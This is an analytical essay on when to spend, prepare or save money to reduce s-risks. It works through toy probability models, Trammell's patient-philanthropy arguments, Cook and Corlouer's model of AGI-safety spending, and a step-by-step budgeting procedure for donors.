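Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on completed research whose results came out after the systems' training data ends, so the answers can't be in that data. People who work on s-risks could run a similar test with their unpublished work. They could give an AI system an argument that convinced them for a year before somebody found the mistake, and see whether the system finds it. If the system misses the mistake, they will know not to rely on it to assess similar arguments.

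The Center on Long-Term Risk has done some work of this kind, including writing an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate and instead reason about what the others would do. In 2025 the center summarised parts of the manual for its collaborators, and one summary describes ways AI systems might need to be "wiser" to avoid such mistakes.

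This preparation could also be wasted, since AI systems may soon write better questions and tests than people do. But writing a question usually takes much less work than answering it, and people who had prepared good test cases would be better able to tell when AI systems could do the research without their help.

### Deciding when to use a measure

Once people or AI systems have designed a measure against an s-risk, someone still has to decide whether to use it. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies that decision in its research on strategic readiness. The center thinks many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, so it is developing tools for judging whether a measure would reduce s-risks or make them worse. It has also published a memo on what makes an intervention robust.

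Safe Pareto improvements show why timing matters. Suppose a company trains its AI system to insist on one improvement, while a rival's system insists on another. Training meant to prevent conflict would then create a new source of it. The company might do better to wait until the systems could verify each other's commitments and had a tested way to choose between improvements. But if it waited too long, one of the systems might have made a commitment that ruled out both improvements.

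AI systems could help by listing ways a proposal might backfire. Letting them decide when to use it would be riskier, because clear feedback on that decision might come only after it was too late to reverse.

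## Dividing effort between acting, preparing and saving

Someone who accepts that there are good arguments both for starting early and for waiting still has to decide how to use a particular sum of money or year of work. A small calculation can show which arguments matter most for a given s-risk. The example below uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A simple model of early work

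Suppose that an s-risk will come about unless somebody prevents it. Three probabilities determine how well deferral works:

- *p* is the chance that the closing date comes before later actors act.
- *c* is the chance that later actors care enough to try, if they still have time.
- *s* is the chance that they succeed if they try.

Leaving the work to later actors prevents the s-risk only if there is still time, they care and they succeed. The probability that all three conditions hold is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *s*.

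Now add one unit of early work, such as a year's work by a small team. Let *a* be the chance that it prevents the s-risk by itself in a future where time runs out. Let Δ*c* and Δ*s* be the amounts by which it raises *c* and *s*. The probability of prevention becomes

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (*c* + Δ*c*) × (*s* + Δ*s*)

Subtracting what deferral would have achieved anyway leaves the gain from early work:

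*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (*s* × Δ*c* + *c* × Δ*s* + Δ*c* × Δ*s*)

Each main term in the gain corresponds to an argument for starting early. The term *p* × *a* corresponds to the argument from lateness, since it covers only futures in which later actors never get the chance to act. The argument from motivation corresponds to (1 − *p*) × *s* × Δ*c*, the value of making later actors more likely to care. The term (1 − *p*) × *c* × Δ*s* corresponds to the argument that later knowledge depends on earlier work. The rest of the gain is a small bonus for raising both *c* and *s*.

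In the formula, persuasion and research also make each other more valuable. Research raises *s*, but its value is multiplied by *c*, so it achieves little if later actors are unlikely to use it. Likewise, persuading people to care achieves little if they would fail anyway.

### Two invented cases

In one case, the s-risk is a conflict between AI systems that carry out threats. Time is short, so *p* is 0.6. Later actors would probably want to prevent the conflict for selfish reasons, so *c* is 0.8, but the problem is hard, so *s* is only 0.5. A unit of early research has a 2% chance of preventing the conflict if time runs out, and raises *s* by 0.02 but doesn't change *c*.

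In the other case, settlers spread wild animals to other planets. This is probably far in the future, so *p* is 0.05. Preventing it would be easy for people who wanted to, so *s* is 0.8, but few people worry about wild animals, so *c* is 0.3. Early work has only a 0.1% chance of preventing the harm if time runs out. It raises *c* by 0.01 and *s* by 0.005.

| | AI conflict | Wild animals on other planets |
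|---|---|---|
| Chance that deferral works | 0.16 | 0.228 |
| Gain from lateness | 0.0120 | 0.00005 |
| Gain from motivation | 0 | 0.0076 |
| Gain from earlier knowledge | 0.0064 | 0.0014 |
| Gain from raising both | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Total gain from early work | 0.0184 | 0.0091 |

For AI conflict, about two-thirds of the gain comes from futures in which time runs out. For wild animals, more than four-fifths comes from motivation, and the closing date hardly matters. A donor who wanted to help with both would therefore fund technical research on threats for AI conflict, and an effort to make people take wild animals seriously.

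The totals measure changes in probability, so a donor would still have to multiply each one by the amount of suffering at stake before deciding whether AI conflict deserves twice as much money.

### Adding a fund to the comparison

Suppose the donor in the AI conflict case could also save. The fund has an 80% chance of surviving with its purpose intact, and it doubles before anyone spends it. Each unit spent later adds 0.03 to the chance of prevention if time remains, which is more than a unit of early work adds, because later researchers know more. Saving one unit now is then worth

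(1 − 0.6) × 0.8 × 2 × 0.03 = 0.0192

This is slightly more than the 0.0184 from early work. Early work becomes the better choice once *p* rises above about 0.62.

| Chance that time runs out (*p*) | Gain from early work | Gain from saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0176 | 0.0288 |
| 0.6 | 0.0184 | 0.0192 |
| 0.8 | 0.0192 | 0.0096 |

Early work has nearly the same value throughout the table because it helps in both kinds of future. Saving is worth three times as much at the top as at the bottom because it helps only if there is still time.

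Nobody can tell a *p* of 0.60 from one of 0.64, so a donor whose best guess is 0.6 has no real reason to prefer saving. Small changes in the other numbers can also favour early work, which is better if the fund's chance of survival is below 77% or if each later unit adds less than 0.029. On DiGiovanni's view, a donor who thinks any *p* between 0.4 and 0.8 is reasonable couldn't rank the two options.

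In the wild animals case, the same fund would be worth 0.0456, five times as much as early work. Saving would still be better unless a later unit added less than 0.006. But the fund might have to last much longer, so an 80% chance of survival is probably too high.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is the possibility that work backfires. Suppose a campaign about wild animals has a one-in-three chance of provoking a backlash that lowers *c* by 0.02, and otherwise raises it by 0.01 as planned. Its average effect on *c* is zero, and the total gain from early work falls from 0.0091 to 0.0015. If the backlash were any more likely, the campaign would, on average, lower the chance that later actors care. Later work can backfire too, but the people doing it may know better what to avoid.

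The model also assumes that early work can prevent the harm by itself only in futures where time runs out. But a treaty against threats signed in 2035 would help in other futures too. If early research on AI conflict had the same 2% chance of success where time remains, that change alone would reverse the result. The value of the research would rise to about 0.023, and it would beat saving whenever *p* was above 0.50.

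The model has only one "later" period, although a real fund can spend in any year. *p* is lower for money saved for five years than for money saved for fifty, so a donor has options between spending now and leaving everything to distant successors. The model also treats *p*, *c* and *s* as unrelated, but the same event might both close off the chance to act early and put indifferent people in charge.

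Taken literally, the model implies that a donor should put everything into whichever option scores higher. Diminishing returns are the main reason to split a large budget. If *p* is 0.65, the first unit of early work adds 0.0186 and a saved unit adds 0.0168. If a second unit of early work would add only 80% as much as the first, or 0.0149, a donor with two units should spend one on early work and save the other.

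### Patient philanthropy

Trammell, like MacAskill, stresses how much savings can grow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that the American stock market returned more than 7% a year on average over the past century, enough to multiply money about a thousandfold. He thinks returns are high partly because most people are impatient and will pay those willing to wait. For example, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as the land itself, so a patient buyer could in effect own the land from year 100 onwards for a tenth of its price.

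He assumes that each doubling of yearly spending does the same amount of extra good and that the present is a typical time. On these assumptions, patient donors as a group should spend a fixed share of their assets each year, equal to the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. This includes the chance of extinction, value drift or somebody seizing the fund. If that chance is 1%, they should spend 1% a year and invest the rest.

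Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the general formula for a household spending a fixed budget, and the same mathematics applies to a lone donor. The best share to spend each year is

(*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*

Here *r* is the rate of return after inflation, *δ* is the yearly discount rate and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the assumption about doublings, *r* drops out and the formula gives *δ*. With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 1% and a *γ* of 2, it gives 3%. If extra spending loses its value slowly enough, the result is negative, which means it is always better to wait another year.

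The discount rate depends on how long funds last. Trammell looked briefly at foundations and other institutions that were meant to last and had fairly clear values, and very tentatively estimated a loss rate of 0.5% a year, or a typical life of about 200 years. Medieval religious orders often went from vows of poverty to palaces in about that time. Reformers sometimes broke away to revive the original ideals, but the money stayed with the old order. Islamic charitable endowments, called waqfs, came to own a large share of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. Many carried out their founders' wishes for a long time before governments seized them or the First World War ended them.

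If a fund has a 0.5% chance of being lost each year, it has a 93% chance of surviving the fourteen years it takes money to double at 5% a year. With 93% instead of 80% in the AI conflict case, saving would be better than early work for any *p* below 0.67.

Trammell also counts some non-financial work as investment. Recruiting people qualifies if they go on to invest or recruit others, but not if they spend everything the following year. Research qualifies if it improves all later work by more than the money would have earned. He warns against calling everything an investment. For example, if a question takes twenty years to answer and nobody needs the answer for a century, a donor could invest the money until year 80 and then pay for much more research. This supports early research on when an s-risk might become unpreventable more than early research on the details of a distant scenario,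 because the timing affects how long donors can wait.

He makes an exception for AI. If transformative AI is likely within about a decade, he agrees that donors have an important and fleeting opportunity to spend. If it is further off, he finds the answer ambiguous, partly because AI might also raise returns or make long-lived institutions more secure.

### How other donors affect the decision

A donor's best choice also depends on what others do. Trammell's 2024 paper studies two funders who care about the same goal but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the impatient funder spends her whole budget early and the patient one waits until later to spend. This gives the impatient funder an advantage, because she can rely on the patient one to pay for what comes after. For a patient funder with only a small share of the money, a legal minimum on yearly spending would be almost as bad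 as losing the entire fund. In 2021, American senators proposed a similar rule for funds in which donors hold money before giving it away.

In a reply to a reader of *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimated how long a patient donor might wait before spending. If a narrow cause has one other funder, with equal wealth and ordinary impatience, the patient donor should start spending after about fifty years. For a goal as broad as raising human consumption, the wait might be around a thousand years, and the fund would probably not survive that long. Preventing s-risks is a narrow cause with few funders, so the fifty-year estimate fits it better. But that estimate doesn't include a deadline for acting, and many forecasts imply that there are fewer than fifty years left to prevent s-risks that depend on AI.

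People have tried the idea on a small scale. The Patient Philanthropy Fund launched with $1 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and had a goal of $100 million (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). Trammell, who sat on its management committee, expected it to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, includes the fund in a programme that received $10.8 million in 2025, a total that also covers other funds and direct gifts.

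### Saving to prevent suffering

In *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, Baumann (2020) doubts part of Trammell's economic argument. If impatient people paid a premium to those who wait, safe long-term investments should have offered high returns, but an Austrian hundred-year bond was yielding 0.88% at the time. Michael Dickens replied that interest rates might rise again, which they did from 2022.

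Baumann concluded that donors would have to invest in shares, and that a cautious donor should discount the average return on them for risk. On his assumptions, a stock portfolio with an expected return of 5.1% is worth the same as a guaranteed 3% to an investor with a typical dislike of risk. Someone who accepts more risk and borrows to invest might get the equivalent of 6.1%. Shares could also collapse in a world war, when a fund to prevent cruelty might be most useful, and governments at war often take private wealth.

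He still thinks saving is especially attractive to people who want to reduce suffering. Most s-risks need very advanced technology, so they would probably come later than the extinction risks that other donors worry about. There were also few urgent ways to reduce s-risks directly. He recommends both financial saving and investments such as movement building and research on priorities. The strongest argument he sees for spending sooner is that s-risks may never again be as neglected as they are now. He also thinks saving makes little sense if transformative AI comes soon.

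*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects to saving on behalf of the poor. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today and they invested it at 7%, it would grow to $8.68 trillion by 2126. They can choose for themselves whether to invest it, so a donor who saves the money for their descendants needs a reason to overrule them. This objection has little force for s-risks, because nobody can give money to digital minds that don't exist yet.

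*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends spending over saving to both patient and urgent longtermists, though it is slightly more favourable to saving for the urgent group. A donor could pursue a goal that is a century away by spending now on training researchers, whereas someone who expects a crisis in ten years may need cash when it comes.

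### How fast to spend on risks from AI

Saving for an unknown date is harder to plan than saving for the distant future. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model this problem with a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for risks from AI. They estimate this at $4 billion. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. The funder aims to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, and a user of the model could define "goes well" as preventing s-risks from AI.

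The model works as follows:

1. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, mostly because new donors join, and by 8.5% in the long run.
2. Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the year's research budget produces only 23% more research.
3. Both stocks decay. Half of any influence disappears in under three years, while research loses about 3% of its value a year. Influence also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive.
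4. When AGI arrives, the two stocks determine the chance of success. The relationship is S-shaped, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end.
5. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates on which AGI might arrive.

The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure in their text.

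| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% a year in 2022, and that those concerned with s-risks from AI were spending about 3%. When Cook later varied nearly all of the assumptions at once, the best plan with a single fixed rate was to spend 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than most figures in the table but still higher than what funders were spending.

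Trammell had reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2020. He guessed that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year, and thought this slightly too fast. The disagreement comes mainly from AI. If savings stop being useful when AI arrives, Trammell's discount rate should include the yearly chance of its arrival. If that chance is the same every year and the median arrival date is twelve years away, it is about 5.6% a year. Under his own rule, effective altruists should then spend more than 5% of their assets a year.

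Cook and Corlouer also tried a version that separates acting from preparing. The funder builds up a stock of skills, people and trust, then uses some of it each year for direct work that soon loses its value. At first, the best plan uses no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. This supports preparing first and acting later, unless AGI is close. Direct work peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so odd that it might count against the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as the movement grows faster than the chance of AGI declines.

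Cook and Corlouer also looked at what happens if the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend a tenth of the money in the last six months made the plan 36% more valuable. It matters that this fraction is small, because a fund that saves everything for the final months may not find enough useful projects, and they expect money to buy very little extra research by then.

The model has about forty adjustable numbers, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that. Cook and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. If universities and companies solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule makes no difference. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which Cook now manages, supported part of the work and depends on donations, so it has an interest in donors spending sooner. But *How do AI timelines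 affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate, simpler model that also favours faster spending when AGI is closer. In that model, unlike Cook and Corlouer's, money left over after AGI still has some value.

### Do later forecasts change the result?

When Cook and Corlouer published their model, Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was 2040, eighteen years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, six years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is twelve years away. The model's recommended spending rate for a median eight years away was 25–35% a year, so the newer forecasts support faster spending than the table's middle column shows. Exactly how much faster is unclear, because other inputs have changed too.

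One is the amount of money, which Cook and Corlouer estimated partly from the $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks later. In their model, a poorer funder saves more, because a small budget has little effect until it has grown enough to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. The same reasoning might apply to the small budgets of s-risk organisations.

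Money may also become plentiful. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who get rich from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy, with much of the early spending aimed at making the transition to AI go well. A pound saved for 2032 might then achieve less because thousands of others would be available for the same work. This is a good reason to spend now on anything those donors will also want to fund. The reason is weaker if they will ignore s-risks, and early work that persuades some of them to address s-risks could be worth more than any fund a small donor could build.

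### A procedure for splitting a budget

A donor can combine these results in five steps.

1. Compare the field's current spending with the rate you think best. Trammell suggests that someone who thinks a community is spending too slowly should spend everything, and someone who thinks it is spending too fast should save everything. A person with £5,000 can't cause diminishing returns, so this is usually the right approach for a small donor. The remaining steps are for larger budgets.
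2. For each s-risk, estimate *p* and the number of years it covers, then convert it into a yearly chance. Add the yearly chance of losing the fund. The total gives a starting rate of spending under Trammell's rule.
3. List the projects that need money now. For each, say whether it would raise *a*, *c* or *s*, and what would make it backfire. Drop any project for which you can't answer.
4. Fund the best projects first, and stop when the next one looks worse than saving. Favour work that nobody else has a reason to pay for.
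5. Put the rest in a fund with a written purpose. Decide in advance who can release the money, which events would justify doing so and which grants could go out quickly.

A hypothetical foundation has £3 million for AI conflict and £2 million for wild animals on other planets. It thinks there is a 60% chance that time will run out on AI conflict within twenty years, or about 4.5% a year. Adding a 0.5% annual chance of losing the fund gives 5%, so it would start by spending £150,000 a year on this cause. For wild animals, it puts the chance of time running out at 5% over a hundred years, or about 0.05% a year. Adding the same 0.5% gives 0.55%, so it would start by spending roughly £11,000 a year on this cause.

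In the medium case in Cook and Corlouer's table, with AGI eight years away, the foundation would spend £900,000 a year on AI conflict. The two figures are too far apart for either to settle how much to spend. The foundation might start at £150,000 and increase its spending as long as it finds projects that pass the third step. It could also use part of the £2 million to train a few researchers, if it expected their influence to grow faster than its investments.

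Someone who has time to give instead of money can't save hours for later. The nearest equivalent is to learn skills, or to earn money and save that. Long training makes sense for someone who expects to work on distant s-risks, but someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the time to act will run out within twenty years might prefer two years of training to eight.

### When to review the plan

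A yearly review is enough for most of the numbers. Each autumn, the donor could update *p*, look at what other funders have spent and check whether the people who control the fund still share its purpose. Some dates deserve a fuller review:

- The end of 2027, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space at around that time. A binding treaty on settlement would change the estimates for wild animals on other planets.
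- The end of 2031, five years from now. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. If it hasn't arrived, the donor should make a new forecast and not simply subtract five years from the old one.
- The date on which the fund would have doubled. If it was meant to buy better-informed work, the donor should check that such work now exists.

Any of the warning signs of an approaching closing date should prompt a review at once.

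### Common errors

- Comparing a saved pound with a spent pound by looking only at interest. Costs may rise as well, and other donors may arrive.
- Copying a rate meant for a whole community. If everyone else spends 3% and the best rate is 10%, a small donor who spends exactly 10% is still saving too much.
- Counting a benefit twice. If new recruits already appear in the model as a higher *c*, their future work can't also count as the return on an investment.
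- Saving without deciding what would make you spend. A fund whose trustees always expect a better opportunity next year will never prevent anything.
- Trusting the decimals. In the AI conflict case, saving beat early work by 0.0008, and one reasonable change to the assumptions reversed the result.
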